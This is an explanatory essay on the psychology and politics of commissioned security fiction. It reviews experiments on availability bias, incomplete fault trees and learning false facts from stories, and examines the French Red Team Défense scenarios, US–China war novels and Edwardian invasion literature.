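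The availability heuristic usually works, because common events are easier to recall than rare ones. It fails when something other than frequency makes an event memorable. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) suggest in *Facts vs. Fears* that a vivid film such as *Jaws* could seriously distort people's view of a risk, but their data come from newspapers. Students and members of the League of Women Voters judged homicide to be about as common a cause of death as stroke, which killed about 11 times as many people. Two newspapers on opposite coasts had a similar bias towards violent deaths. The correlations between people's estimates and the number of deaths reported were 0.89 and 0.85, after allowing for how common each cause really was.

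These correlations are strikingly high, but Slovic and colleagues point out that newspapers could be printing what their readers already think important. They also didn't test how watching a film such as *Jaws* affects people's judgement.

### Causes missing from a list

The best experimental case for prompting officials' imagination is a 1978 study by Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, which they retold in *Facts vs. Fears*. They showed students a fault tree for a car that won't start. A fault tree is a diagram that divides the possible causes of a failure into branches. The full version had six branches and a seventh for "all other problems". Some students saw a version with three of the six branches missing. Everyone estimated how many of every 100 starting failures each branch caused, and the numbers had to add up to 100.

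Students who understood that their diagram was incomplete should have moved the missing causes into "all other problems". Mostly they did not:

| Cause | Full diagram (93 students) | Only battery, fuel and engine shown (29 students) | Only starting system, ignition and mischief shown (26 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 | – |
| Starting system | 19.5 | – | 35.7 |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | – |
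| Ignition system | 14.4 | – | 34.3 |
| Engine | 7.6 | 11.6 | – |
| Mischief | 5.1 | – | 7.3 |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 | 22.7 |
| What "all other problems" should have been | 7.8 | 46.8 | 61.1 |

Students whose diagram left out the starting system, ignition and mischief attributed 14 of every 100 failures to "all other problems", when they should have attributed about 47. In a second study, people with an incomplete diagram also thought starting failures of any kind were less likely than people with the full diagram did.

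Slovic and colleagues repeated the test with professional mechanics, who had about 15 years of experience on average, and found them almost as insensitive to missing branches as the students. By the study's own figures, the mechanics did slightly better than that. Those whose diagram lacked three branches gave "all other problems" 21.5 in every 100, when the answers of mechanics with the full diagram implied about 44. Their answer was roughly half of what it should have been, while that of comparable students was less than a third. There were only 29 mechanics, so the difference could be luck. But *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* describes a later experiment with a similar result, in which people who knew more about the subject were less biased by missing branches but still failed to adjust completely.

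A government's list of threats can be incomplete in the same way as the diagram. Telling officials to keep an open mind about "other threats" would be like printing "all other problems" at the bottom of it. The experiment suggests that this does little, and that somebody has to name the missing possibilities. A novelist could do this, but so could an engineer with a checklist.

### Why both findings can be true

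Tversky and Kahneman found that people give too much weight to a possibility once somebody has described it, and the fault-tree study found that they give too little weight to possibilities that nobody has described. In both cases, people judge by what is in front of them. Students whose diagrams were missing three branches made both errors. They neglected the missing causes and raised the battery's share from 26 to 43 percent.

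A single story therefore corrects any previous neglect of the danger it describes, but it also draws attention away from dangers that have no story. Whether officials' estimates improve depends on how badly they had neglected that danger and on what else they read. Ten stories should do less damage than one if they cover different dangers.

Officials who read several stories and judge them one at a time can also end up with probabilities that total more than 100%. Fischhoff and colleagues made their students' answers add up to 100, but officials reading scenarios days apart have no such constraint. Suppose an official puts the chances of four possible outcomes of a border dispute at 40% for settlement, 40% for stalemate, 15% for limited war and 5% for full-scale war. The official then reads a persuasive story about each outcome and raises each estimate by ten percentage points. The total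 is now 140%, but it can't exceed 100% because only one of the four outcomes can happen.

The estimates remain distorted after they are scaled back to total 100%. Settlement and stalemate fall to about 36% each, limited war rises to 18%, and full-scale war rises to 11%, more than double the original figure. The official has learned nothing about the dispute except that someone could write a story about each possible outcome. Equally persuasive stories favour the least likely outcome, so a set of scenarios can inflate fear of the worst one even when the writers include happy endings.

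Open-minded people may be especially easily swayed by stories. Collins recounts in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked various experts to predict future events and followed the results for almost 20 years. According to a summary by CXO Advisory, the best human forecasters were "moderate foxes", eclectic thinkers who tolerated counterarguments and hedged their predictions. Those habits help when the counterargument is good. But a person who takes every possibility seriously is likely to give some credit to every story, whereas someone committed to one big theory can dismiss the stories that don't fit.

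Training may be a fairly simple remedy. The Good Judgment Project, a later forecasting project, gave its forecasters less than an hour of training a year, in either probabilistic reasoning or scenario development. The scenario training covered assumptions, drivers of change, and best and worst cases, but it also taught people to make the probabilities of all the options add up to 100%. Collins, in *Better forecasting*, describes the project's training as a rare case in which teaching people to overcome their biases improved their decisions. This is some evidence for scenarios as a disciplined exercise for forecasters, but the training did not require them to read fiction.

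Tversky and Kahneman thought that scenarios could usefully stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome was feasible, or set bounds on its probability, but they objected to using them as the main way to estimate probabilities. They noted that stories also bias judgement towards a plan that succeeds through a series of likely steps, over an equally probable failure that could happen in many unlikely ways. A writer can narrate the success of a plot against a port much more easily than the many small mishaps that might stop it.

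### Schneier's inference from software projects

In his 2009 essay on homeland security, Schneier gave a psychological argument for his claim that movie plots inflate fear. He started from research in another field that had found the opposite effect. Jørgensen, in *Identification of More Risks Can Lead to Increased Over-Optimism of and Over-Confidence*, ran four experiments in which some software professionals listed a few risks to a project and others spent more effort on listing them. All the participants then estimated how much work the project would take, how likely it was to succeed, or both.

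| Participants | Average number of risks listed (less effort / more effort) | Median estimate of work needed | Median probability of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 developers in Ukraine | 2.5 / 3.0 | 160 / 150 hours | 80% / 80% |
| 49 developers in Vietnam | 1.0 / 3.4 | 120 / 80 hours | 80% / 85% |
| 50 developers in Poland | 1.0 / 4.1 | 316 / 200 hours | 70% / 80% |
| 29 project managers in Norway | 2.9 / 7.9 | not asked | 55% / 70% |

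People who tried harder to identify possible problems expected less trouble. Their optimism was probably mistaken, because four companies had already built the system that the Polish developers were estimating, and had taken a median of about 700 hours.

None of the differences is convincing alone. Researchers usually want a p-value below 0.05, meaning that a difference at least this large would occur less than one time in twenty if the extra effort had no effect. Jørgensen's p-values ranged from 0.05 to 0.3, even with one-sided tests, which count only differences in the expected direction. But all the differences were in the same direction. Combining them with Stouffer's method, a standard way to pool independent experiments, gives a p-value of roughly 0.02 for confidence in success and 0.06 for the estimates of work. This makes the effect on confidence fairly credible and the effect on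 work estimates suggestive.

Jørgensen offers several explanations and cannot choose between them. Listing risks may make people feel in control of them. People also tend to name serious risks first, so a longer list ends with trivial ones, and the last items weigh too heavily in their overall impression. The Polish experiment supports part of this explanation, since 15 of the 25 developers who made longer lists rated their first risk as highly severe, while only three rated their last one that way. Or people may notice how hard it was to think of one more problem and conclude that there can't be many. Jørgensen cites an experiment by Sanna and Schwarz in which students who listed 12 ways to fail an exam expected a better result than students who listed three.

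Schneier applies the same explanations to terrorism, but in the opposite direction. Novelists come up with their most outlandish and frightening plot last, whereas the last risk a software engineer lists is a dull one. The novelist's last plot is also the freshest in memory, and it makes officials feel less in control. He adds that a long list may act as an anchor, so that people who hear of 137 risks will assume there are more risks in total, even if they know that 137 is absurd.

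This hypothesis is reasonable, but Schneier didn't test it, and Jørgensen's experiments can't substitute for a test because they found the opposite. The explanations predict different effects depending on who imagines the attacks. If officials have to invent 12 attacks themselves, they may struggle with the last few and decide that the country is fairly safe, like the students with their exam. If novelists give them 12 finished attacks, they don't have to think of any, and the availability heuristic should make them more afraid. Schneier would then be right about reading FICINT but possibly wrong about brainstorming.

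Jørgensen's data also suggest that listing more risks may make people feel more competent, a danger almost the reverse of the one that worries Schneier. Among the Ukrainian developers who listed fewer risks, 72% rated their general competence as good or very good before the experiment, and 64% gave their competence for the project itself those ratings afterwards. Among those who listed more risks, the figures were 69% and 74%. The Vietnamese and Polish developers who listed more risks also felt more competent than those who listed fewer. Officials who spend a day imagining disasters might likewise feel prepared without having made any preparations.

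An estimate can be called too high only if the true value is known. Jørgensen knew that the Polish developers' work had taken 700 hours. Nobody has a comparable figure for next year's terrorist attacks. Even an experiment in which stories made officials more afraid therefore wouldn't show that they had become too afraid, since they might have been complacent before.

Jørgensen's practical advice is easier to apply to governments than his result. He recommends estimating the work on the assumption that nothing unusual happens, then listing the risks, adding the expected extra work from each one, and adding an allowance for risks nobody has thought of. Each new risk can then only raise the estimate, however the list affects the estimator's mood. A ministry could do something similar by recording its estimate of a danger before anyone reads a story about it, and then asking what in the story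 justifies a change.

### False facts learned from stories

A story can be wrong about facts as well as probability. Most FICINT contains a good deal of factual material about weapons, places and organisations, and psychologists have studied how false information in a story affects readers.

Marsh, Meade and Roediger (2003), in *Learning Facts From Fiction*, had people read short stories that contained information about the real world. Readers relied on the stories for facts, even when a story contradicted something relatively well known. Marsh and Fazio (2006), in *Learning errors from fiction*, then tried three ways of making readers more careful. Warning students that the stories contained errors didn't reduce their reliance on them. Simpler stories, written for 12-year-olds, didn't reduce it either, though they should have left the students with attention to spare. Having students press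 a key whenever they noticed an error did help, but they later repeated about 5% of the errors they had identified, according to Dreyer's (2013) summary of the study.

Appel and Richter found in 2007 that false statements in a fictional narrative became more persuasive after two weeks. An officer who reads a story on leave might therefore find its false claims more convincing by the time he uses it in a meeting.

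Cole and Singer require endnotes that give sources, which should keep errors out if the writers are careful. The endnotes protect readers less well, because they are more like the general warnings that failed than the constant checking that partly worked. The invented parts of a FICINT story are also a problem because they are meant to look real. A reader who remembers that a certain missile has a range of 800 kilometres may not remember whether the number came from an endnote or from the plot.

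These experiments do not show that fiction misleads readers more than a factual report with the same errors. *Learning misinformation from fictional sources* gives reasons to expect either result. Readers absorbed in a story may lose touch with what they already know and so miss the errors, but they also concentrate on how the events fit together and may never commit an isolated false detail to memory. Labelling a story as fiction may not change how people read it. In *When Fiction Is Just as Real as Fact*, Hartung, Withers and colleagues (2017) gave 1,742 people online a story labelled as based on either true or fictional events, and found no difference in how they read it.

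### Films about killer robots

Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons call the weapons "killer robots", and opponents accuse the campaigners of using Hollywood to scare the public. The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested whether fiction changes opinions about this policy with a representative sample of 1,000 Americans, and described the results on Good Authority. They asked everyone which of a number of popular films and series they had seen, including several with killer robots. Half of the sample answered these questions before the ones about autonomous weapons, so that the films would be on their minds, and the other half answered them afterwards. Young and Carpenter also varied whether the survey used the phrase "killer robots".

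Neither the phrase nor the reminder had a significant effect across the whole sample. People who had watched a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, and the reminder strengthened opposition among the most devoted viewers. When respondents explained their fears in their own words, few gave science fiction as a reason, and most raised moral or tactical objections.

The survey is good evidence against the idea that a passing mention of *The Terminator* frightens the public into supporting a policy. It is weaker evidence about the effects of watching films over a lifetime. Young and Carpenter could randomise the order of the questions, but not who had grown up watching films about killer robots, and people may enjoy such films for the same reasons they dislike autonomous weapons. Being asked whether you have seen a film also has little in common with reading a 30-page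 story about your own job.

The effect among devoted viewers still deserves some attention, since a small group can have a large influence if its members run the campaign or write the policy. In separate research for *Rethinking the Political Science Fiction Nexus*, Carpenter interviewed leading advocates and attended the main campaign events. This brought her closer to the people who shape policy than a survey could, but without a comparison group she couldn't isolate the fiction's effect.

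### From students to officials

Most of these participants were students who answered a few questions with nothing at stake. Officials know more about their subject, have to defend their conclusions, and rarely decide alone. However, the evidence from physicians, mechanics and professional forecasters suggests that knowledge of the subject at best reduces such errors.

Working in a group might help more. When Tversky and Kahneman discussed the symptom problem with 24 other physicians who had also got it wrong, most were surprised and dismayed, and none defended the answer. A committee needs only one member who spots the mistake and can explain it. But colleagues who have all read the same story have had their attention drawn to the same danger, and laboratory experiments don't show how a superior's enthusiasm for the story affects a meeting.

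The experiments also expose people to a scenario much more briefly than government exercises do. A sentence about Poland takes a few seconds to read, while the writers and officers in the French Red Team programme work on a scenario for months. They have more time to be persuaded by a vivid plot, though sceptics also have more time to criticise it. An experiment with students can establish that a bias exists, but a ministry can't use it to predict how large the bias will be after months of work, or whether it will change a budget.

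None of these experiments compares FICINT with an ordinary report. Carroll's students imagined an event without reading a story, Marsh and Fazio's readers had no factual report to compare with the fiction, and Young and Carpenter asked about films that people had seen years before. The experiments therefore neither directly support nor refute Cole and Singer's claim that a story will serve busy officials better than a white paper.

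A ministry that already commissions such stories could run the comparison cheaply. It could add a third group of officers who read nothing, and plant the same harmless error in both the story and the report. Two weeks later, it could ask all the officers to list the dangers they think their unit faces, estimate the probabilities of a fixed set of outcomes, and take a short factual quiz. The lists would show whether the story had led officers to think of more dangers or had only replaced one danger with another. The probability estimates would be the first real test of Schneier's claim about fear, and the quiz would show how many officers believed the error.

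## What close readings of the stories find

Unlike the psychologists, scholars of politics and literature have studied the stories that governments and their advisers publish, and have tried to work out their purpose. When a ministry pays for a story, chooses its theme and advertises it, the text is good evidence of what the ministry wants people to think about, but much weaker evidence of what people think after reading it.

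### An army that restores reality

"Chronicle of a Cultural Death Foretold" is one of the best-known scenarios from Red Team Défense, the French defence ministry's programme. It begins in the 2020s with the spread of "safe spheres", online communities that people enter through augmented-reality glasses, earpieces or chips under the skin. Each sphere alters what its members see and hear. Some turn the world into a game, while others add sacred images or remove whatever might offend. By 2040, 90% of Europeans belong to a sphere, and they no longer share a reality.

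Micheletti (2022), in *Le renseignement d'intérêt militaire dans les safe spheres*, a research note for the French army, dates the story's events. On 12 October 2045, a biological attack hits Grande-City, a flooded city outside France. Within hours, the French army launches an operation to bring French citizens home. It sets up six evacuation points, but many of the citizens object to the conditions or distrust the soldiers. When ferries carry them away, boats from the mainland come out to stop the ferries because people there fear infection. In 2047, the army begins a second operation, "Securing the Real", to control the zones of alternative reality. In 2050, it still expects to need several years to shut down the most virulent spheres.

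In *How military forecasting projects can promote exceptionalist militarism*, the political scientist Eric Sangar (2025) reads this plot as a message about who should be in charge. He uses "exceptionalist militarism" to mean that armed forces justify an extraordinary expansion of their influence by claiming that only they can deal with threats to a society's existence. In the Chronicle, the army can hold society together when civilian institutions cannot.

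Sangar studies the programme's public output, which includes text, illustrations, videos and interviews with fictional experts. He examines how the ministry distributed it and how the press received it, and considers both in the context of recent disputes between French governments and generals. In *Deciphering the militarizing effect of military practices of threat forecasting* (2025), a summary for general readers, he mentions General Pierre de Villiers, who resigned in 2017 after a public dispute with President Macron over the defence budget. He also cites a 2021 open letter in which retired generals warned of a collapse of civilisation. The Chronicle's fragmented society resembles the one in the letter, and Sangar thinks the scenario draws on the same fears.

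He calls the programme a "securitizing move", meaning that it presents an issue as a threat so grave that it justifies exceptional measures. In the Chronicle, soldiers deal with disputes over what is true, which schools, newspapers and courts would normally handle.

The official synopsis portrays civilians more favorably than Sangar's summary of the plot does. According to Université PSL's *Red Team Defense*, the army carries out the evacuation by order of the European Union and has to convince the public that it is acting legitimately. Afterwards, it helps the previous authorities at their request. The government that crumbles is Grande-City's, while France can still run a strict protocol for the returning evacuees. Sangar also says the army restores a shared sense of reality and a unified nation-state, but in Micheletti's version that work is unfinished in 2050. Sangar's main point still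 holds, because soldiers spend years reducing communities' influence over their own members.

The programme's other published plots fit his interpretation less well, because they are more about soldiers in trouble than soldiers in charge. In "P-Nation", as Roussié and colleagues describe it, climate refugees join people who have refused the microchips that states implant in their citizens. Together they form a nation of floating slums that raids the land for what it needs. "The Sublime Porte Reopens" is about a stalemate between a nationalist junta in Troy and the Ionians and Thracians, whom Carthage supports. The two sides face each other across two networks of missile defences until a crude nuclear weapon explodes in the atmosphere. The ministère des Armées' *La Red Team Défense dévoile ses nouveaux scénarios de menaces* (2022) describes the second season's two scenarios. In one, soldiers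 run short of energy as they try to free a group of scientists before the monsoon. In the other, genetic engineering has gone wrong and deadly vegetation spreads across the area of operations.

Another possible explanation for the Chronicle's plot is the writers' brief. Minvielle and Wathelet (2023), who worked on the programme, say in *Quand l'armure ne fait pas le soldat* that its purpose is to produce conflicts in which French forces get into difficulty. A writer with that brief has to give the army something to do, and the easiest way is to let everybody else fail first. So the plot is poor evidence that anybody intended to promote military rule, especially as a civilian minister launched the programme and the writers had no military experience. The plot could have the same effect on readers whatever the intention.

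Comparing these stories with ones written for a civilian ministry would help to show whether the habit of having civilian institutions collapse until soldiers arrive comes from the genre or from the customer. Emmanuel Chiva, who then ran the defence innovation agency, told the parliamentary inquiry that the ecology ministry and others had approached the programme. If stories written for the ecology ministry followed the same pattern, the habit would come from the genre, whereas if engineers and mayors resolved the crisis, it would come from the customer.

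### What readers made of them

In securitisation theory, a securitising move succeeds only if its audience accepts that the threat justifies exceptional measures. Close reading can identify the move but can't show whether readers accept it, and there is little evidence on readers of the French scenarios.

Sangar reports that the book of first-season scenarios became a bestseller and that France 24, Le Monde and France Culture praised the scenarios as imaginative and plausible. Some journalists remarked that the scenarios felt close to current events. Other coverage simply repeated the ministry's account, as the title of The Connexion's *French sci-fi writers imagine future wars so the army can prepare* does. There was some critical debate, although Sangar says it was completely absent. Minvielle and Wathelet list a protest by a science fiction publisher at a festival in 2019, a critical podcast,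 and articles in Mediapart and Socialter. These critics mostly accused the army of taking over an imagination that belonged to writers, which is a different complaint from Sangar's.

Micheletti's note is more informative than the reviews because it shows how one analyst inside the army used the story. She treats the safe spheres as "virtual grey zones" and plans how to fight in them. Agents would infiltrate hostile spheres with avatars, soldiers would carry small sensors to pick up signals from nearby glasses and implants, and the army would destroy spheres by combining physical attacks, cyber operations and influence. She asks which state's laws would apply to the networks, but not which civilian authority would approve the infiltration. That is roughly what Sangar would predict, although Micheletti has enemy territory in mind and her note is not the army's official position.

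Supporters of the programme could cite the same note. Micheletti also concludes that a soldier who relies on augmented reality might freeze when given too much information, and that the army needs to control its own data storage. Both problems could arise in a world without safe spheres. Micheletti evidently took both a useful stress test and a questionable new mission from the same story.

Members of parliament also read the stories. Thomas Gassilloud, the inquiry's rapporteur, told Chiva that the present was no longer so far from the Chronicle, and asked whether it could help the Bronner commission, a government panel on online disinformation. Chiva said he hoped so. Within months of publication, a scenario commissioned by the defence ministry was being suggested as guidance for civilian policy. On 14 July 2026, Atlantico's *Et si l’armée était le seul endroit où l’on est encore capable*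 (2026) asked whether the army was the only place in France still able to think ahead. It cited the Red Team and praised soldiers for adapting with what they have, far from the heaviness of public debate. This is close to the attitude that worries Sangar. But Atlantico also attributes this ability to the thirty-year life of weapons and the laws that fix military spending in advance, and people admired armies for decisiveness long before 2019.

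Such examples can show that an interpretation is possible and that somebody holds it, but not how common it is or whether the story produced it. *Interrogating the imaginary turn* (Biegon, Ølgaard and Watts, 2026) finds a similar weakness across research on "imaginaries", the shared ideas about technology and war that shape policy. It concludes that scholars of imaginaries have paid little attention to method.

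An experiment could test Sangar's claim about the public fairly directly. Researchers would show one group the Chronicle's video, a second group an edited version in which a civilian agency runs the evacuation and the work that follows, and a third group something unrelated. All three groups would then say who should deal with disinformation and how much power they would give the army in an emergency. If the first two groups gave the same answers, the army's role in the plot would have little effect on viewers' opinions.

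### Publicity, and the programme's defence

The stories are partly public relations, by Chiva's own account. He told the inquiry that the programme's *savoir-faire* (know-how) was inseparable from *faire-savoir* (letting people know). When Gassilloud asked whether the project made the ministry more attractive, Chiva said he was convinced it did, and he described the Red Team as a good way to reach people who might one day work for a ministry. The ministry offered journalists the illustrators' pictures and put a recording of the second season's presentation on YouTube. Visitors to the programme's website could launch simulated attacks on one of the missile-defence networks and watch the network defend itself.

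*Deciphering the militarizing effect* argues that this publicity sets the French programme apart from its American and British counterparts. The difference is one of degree, since the Cyberspace Solarium Commission also put its short story at the front of a public report. *The Seers and the Guards* (2026), a conference paper about French and American military fictions, draws on 18 interviews, the stories themselves, and observation at several of the French military's public events, a broader base of evidence than most work on the subject. It argues that the fictions are not just propaganda, but also help Western armed forces agree on which threats are "emerging" and encourage members of parliament and young people to adopt military priorities. It also finds a consistent distrust of the public in the stories. This is easy to see in the Chronicle, where citizens can't take in official announcements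 and resist being rescued.

The programme's staff defend it on different grounds. Minvielle and Wathelet argue that no format or subject is good or bad in itself, and that a fiction works if it engages the people it is meant for. By that standard, being vivid and emotional is not a fault. But the stories are meant for both the ministry's specialists and the general public, and pleasing both is hard. Readers who expect literary science fiction find that the stories lack a touch of madness, while officials who expect ordinary forecasts find the assumptions too radical. Chiva wanted to frighten officers and engineers into thinking about how to adapt, according to Protothema's *French sci-fi writers set out to “scare” the military establishment* (2021).

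Fayet and Férey explain why an army in particular might need fiction to encourage criticism. Officers share the same basic training and depend on their superiors' ratings for promotion, so criticism can look like insolence. They cite American research in which the most highly rated senior officers were the least likely to try new ideas at work. A captain can criticise an invented war without criticising anything a general wrote. People who work on foresight in the ministry told them that the programme had "opened the chakras" of the hierarchy and provoked interest in neglected subjects such as the environment and cognitive warfare. These reports are encouraging, but they come from specialists who benefit when their superiors take an interest in foresight, and Fayet and Férey add that the scenarios had not yet reached the whole ministry.

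Another defence is that critics have read the wrong texts, because the public sees a reworked version of the scenarios and some remain classified. This is a fair response to anyone who judges the programme's foresight from its books, since the most useful material may be secret. But it doesn't answer Sangar, who studies what the ministry tells the public. For that, the reworked version is better evidence than the original, because the ministry had a second chance to decide what people should read. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the classified scenarios are any better.

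The need to engage readers has drawbacks, which the staff describe openly. One scenario in the second season features Enskin, a suit that captures energy from a soldier's body heat, movements and impacts. Minvielle and Wathelet admit that it can look more conformist than the programme's other designs. The designers based it on technology already in development, partly to convince soldiers that the subject mattered. Roussié and colleagues likewise say that a scenario has to be plausible, because otherwise the audience spends the whole discussion on whether it could happen. Both decisions are sensible, but they bring the stories closer to what officers already believe, although the minister had asked the writers to astonish her.

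The published scenarios never name a real adversary, for diplomatic reasons, and Fayet and Férey think this makes them harder for the ministry to use. The disguise can be easy to see through, as with the Sublime Porte, a name for the Ottoman government, and Troy, whose ruins are in Turkey. An Amazon customer whom Minvielle and Wathelet quote found the made-up countries extremely disappointing, called the style bone dry and gave up before the end. This one reader's reaction gives some reason to doubt the charge that the French scenarios are mere entertainment.

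### The national security novel

In the United States, writers were producing these stories before the government became a customer. In his article *The National Security Novel* (2025), published in *Critical Inquiry*, the Danish literary scholar Anders Engberg-Pedersen examines how Cole and Singer have built their genre since 2015. Like Sangar, he calls the process securitisation, but Sangar means that the stories turn a social problem into a threat for the army to handle. Engberg-Pedersen argues that literature has gradually merged with policy and military strategy, so that the novel becomes another instrument of national security.

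Engberg-Pedersen had already made a harsher version of the case in an interview with the Danish newspaper Politiken, which a blogger translated roughly in *The war and the future, fictional or not* (2022). He compared *Ghost Fleet*, Cole and Singer's novel about a war with China, to older literature that became propaganda by creating the ultimate image of an enemy. His *Martial Aesthetics* (2023) traces the military's interest in art back to the eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries. *A New Breed of War Poet*, a review of the book in Law & Liberty, quotes him as calling the result "an obscene perversion of the traditional field of aesthetics". This is a moral objection about what literature is for, so it applies even to a national security novel that is accurate and helps officers to prepare.

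His latest observation, that the futures in this new military science fiction are strikingly alike, is easier to test. It appears in *Redskab i sikkerhedens tjeneste* (Engberg-Pedersen, 2026), an article published in the Danish weekly Weekendavisen in November. The article opens with a workshop that Singer and Cole held in late summer 2022 at the Joint Special Operations University in Tampa, Florida. Forty soldiers came to learn to write fiction. They had to imagine political and military threats and develop them into short stories, the best of which would appear beside Singer and Cole's own in an anthology for American special forces.

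If the stories were alike, they would widen officials' imagination less than promised. Suppose ten stories each contain three dangers. Officials would have 30 possibilities to compare with their own list if all the dangers were different, but only 12 if the same two appeared in every story. Repetition also makes the recurring dangers easier to remember, so they seem more likely (the availability heuristic). An official may even take the agreement as independent confirmation, even though all ten writers had attended the same course.

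Cole and Singer's rules probably encourage this, since writers who have to document their facts and avoid distant technology will often read the same research and extend the same trends. To counter it, the French programme's team analysed tens of thousands of images on one theme to find the conventional way of picturing it, and then looked for alternatives. But the programme's writers were all French apart from one Belgian, and environmental damage appears in every scenario. Roussié and colleagues take this as proof that armies must think about the environment. It could equally reflect what a dozen or so French-speaking writers were worried about around 2020.

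Singer and Cole (2025) give a good reply in *Ghost Fleet, Ten Years Later*, at least for their first novel. When they began it in 2012, most American security experts expected more counterterrorism and counterinsurgency, and war with China was not the fashionable subject. Engberg-Pedersen could still be right about the genre today, because the success of an original novel can lead later ones to imitate it.

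Nobody seems to have counted how often the stories overlap with each other or with official threat assessments. Two people working independently could record the enemy, the opening attack, the decisive technology and the outcome of every story in a large sample, then do the same for official assessments from the year before each story appeared. The overlap among the stories would test Engberg-Pedersen's impression. The overlap with official assessments would test whether the stories provide the promised new ideas, which they would not if officials had already written down everything the novelists imagined.

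### Three wars between America and China

In *The Uses and Limits of Speculative Fiction*, Colonel Mark Jacobsen compares three novels about a war between the United States and China. Jacobsen, an American Air Force officer who helps to run a strategy programme at the Air University, is sympathetic to the genre. He thinks that all three novels stretch the imagination, and that *Ghost Fleet* helped to popularise the idea that such a war was possible at a time when official American strategy still welcomed China's rise. But he thinks none of them is adequate for thinking about strategy.

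| Novel | How the war starts | Nuclear escalation | How the fighting ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ghost Fleet* (2015), by Singer and Cole | The "Directorate", which has replaced the Chinese Communist Party, makes a surprise attack and occupies Hawaii | Almost absent | A shot from an experimental railgun hits a decisive target |
| *2034* (2021), by Elliot Ackerman and James Stavridis | Cyberattacks hit American ships in the South China Sea and seize control of an F-35 fighter in Iran | Central to the plot | A powerful third country intervenes |
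| *White Sun War* (2023), by Mick Ryan | China invades Taiwan under cover of a military exercise | Sidestepped in the final chapters | The United States reveals extraordinary technology that it had held in reserve |

Jacobsen thinks none of the novels gives a sensible strategic reason for the war. He believes a good reason is hard to find because such a war would be a catastrophe for both sides with no clear end, so he doesn't blame a lack of imagination. A novelist who has promised readers the next world war has to start it even without a plausible cause, whereas an analyst who found no plausible path to war could report that as a result. Singer and Cole replace the Communist Party with the Directorate, which New Lines Magazine's *The Imagined Intelligence Seducing the Military* describes as a council of officers and business tycoons. They therefore don't have to work out what the actual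 Party wants and what it would risk.

Jacobsen also complains that cyber weapons in the stories work like magic. They arrive without warning, do exactly what the attacker intended and rarely go wrong. In *2034*, a global Chinese plan meets hardly any of the friction that disrupts real operations. This suits a plot because an invisible weapon can disable the stronger side in the first chapter and needs little explanation. But Jacobsen finds the same exaggeration in non-fiction debate about China, so storytelling isn't the only cause. In 2023 he judged that real systems would fall far short of the ones in *White Sun War*, which is set in 2028. That judgement is also a forecast, and it could become outdated as quickly as the novels.

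Gadgets raise a similar problem. Halfway through *Ghost Fleet*, an admiral says that a working railgun could change the whole war, and at the climax it does. Readers like a device to matter later in the story once an author has drawn attention to it. Promising weapons in real programmes may fail, so an officer who learns from the novel that the new gun wins is mistaking a convention of thrillers for a lesson about war. Jacobsen also sees in the novel an old American expectation that better technology and a few tactical victories will add up to winning a war.

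*2034* shows that a war novel doesn't have to play down the risk of nuclear escalation. Jacobsen says this risk would overshadow any real war between the two countries. It would also overshadow the sea battles and last stands that make a war novel exciting, which may be why the other two books keep it in the background. But putting it at the centre weakens other parts of *2034*. Much of the action takes place in conference rooms, the American Air Force never appears, and the only real villain is a hawkish national security adviser. Ackerman and Stavridis had a message about hubris, and Jacobsen suggests reading the book as a parable.

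In all three stories, the authors had trouble with the ending. Jacobsen calls each ending a *deus ex machina*, a sudden outside rescue that nothing earlier in the plot has made likely. *White Sun War* seems to end in an allied victory, but in the epilogue, Taiwan turns out to be only the first campaign of a much larger war. Novelists have to end their stories, even though a war between nuclear powers might drag on for years.

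So the criticism that the need to entertain distorts the story holds up better against these novels than against the French scenarios. The novelists' errors tend to fall where the plot needs help, at the start, the turning point and the end, which is also where a strategist most needs realism. The middle is often better. Jacobsen finds *White Sun War* the most realistic of the three, with careful attention to tactics, allies and domestic politics. Its realism, however, led to an opening that any American military planner in the Pacific would already expect.

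Readers learn more from the three books together than from any one of them, because each author neglects something that another takes seriously. Three well-informed teams, working separately, also failed to find a believable way for this war to end, and Jacobsen suggests that this may be the most important lesson for strategists. A ministry could collect such lessons deliberately by asking each writer to submit, with the story, a list of the places where they had to force the plot to make it work.

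## Stories that moved governments

Some critics say that official fiction changes nothing, while others say it leads governments to change the wrong things. Both criticisms are about what governments did, so committee minutes, budgets and diaries are better evidence than the stories themselves.

The literary scholar Will Slocombe (2021) gives the first charge some support in *Militaries plunder science fiction for technology ideas*. Slocombe, who has worked with members of the armed forces, finds that even planners who take ideas from science fiction distance themselves from it. A report on human augmentation by British and German defence planners hardly mentioned the novels that had explored the subject for decades. Slocombe thinks this was a loss, because fiction is better at imagining what a technology does to people than at inventing it.

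The evidence against the first charge comes from a few cases that are famous because something happened afterwards. Moran and Johnson, in *In the Service of Empire*, estimate that about 300 spy novels appeared in Britain between 1901 and 1914, and only a few are known for having interested officials. Other stories failed in their purpose. George Chesney wrote *The Battle of Dorking* (1871) to persuade readers to volunteer as reservists, but recruitment stayed disastrous. In 1895, the newspaper owner Alfred Harmsworth published a serial about a siege of Portsmouth while standing for Parliament there as a Conservative, but both Liberals kept their seats. Famous cases show that a story can influence a government, and how, but not how often this happens.

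### William Le Queux and the German spies

William Le Queux was one of the best-paid British novelists of his day and often claimed to be a spy. His novel *The Invasion of 1910* was serialized in the Daily Mail from 14 March 1906. In the novel, a German army lands in England and besieges London after about a hundred spies have cut telephone lines and wrecked bridges and railways. Le Queux blames an incompetent government and an apathetic public, and calls for military training for all men. Lord Roberts, a retired field marshal and national hero, campaigned for the same policy and endorsed the serial. According to *Staging the state of exception* (Morrison, 2025), the two men spent four months touring southern and eastern England at the newspaper's expense, looking for likely lines of attack.

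The Mail sent men dressed as German soldiers through London to advertise the story, and its circulation rose by 80,000. Two other well-known claims have weaker support. Melby (2019), in *Empire and Nation in British Future-War and Invasion-Scare Fiction, 1871–1914*, points out that the figure of a million copies sold comes from Le Queux himself. The other claim, which historians often repeat, is that Harmsworth rerouted the invaders through bigger towns to sell more newspapers. Melby traces it to a 1951 memoir whose author does not explain how he knew.

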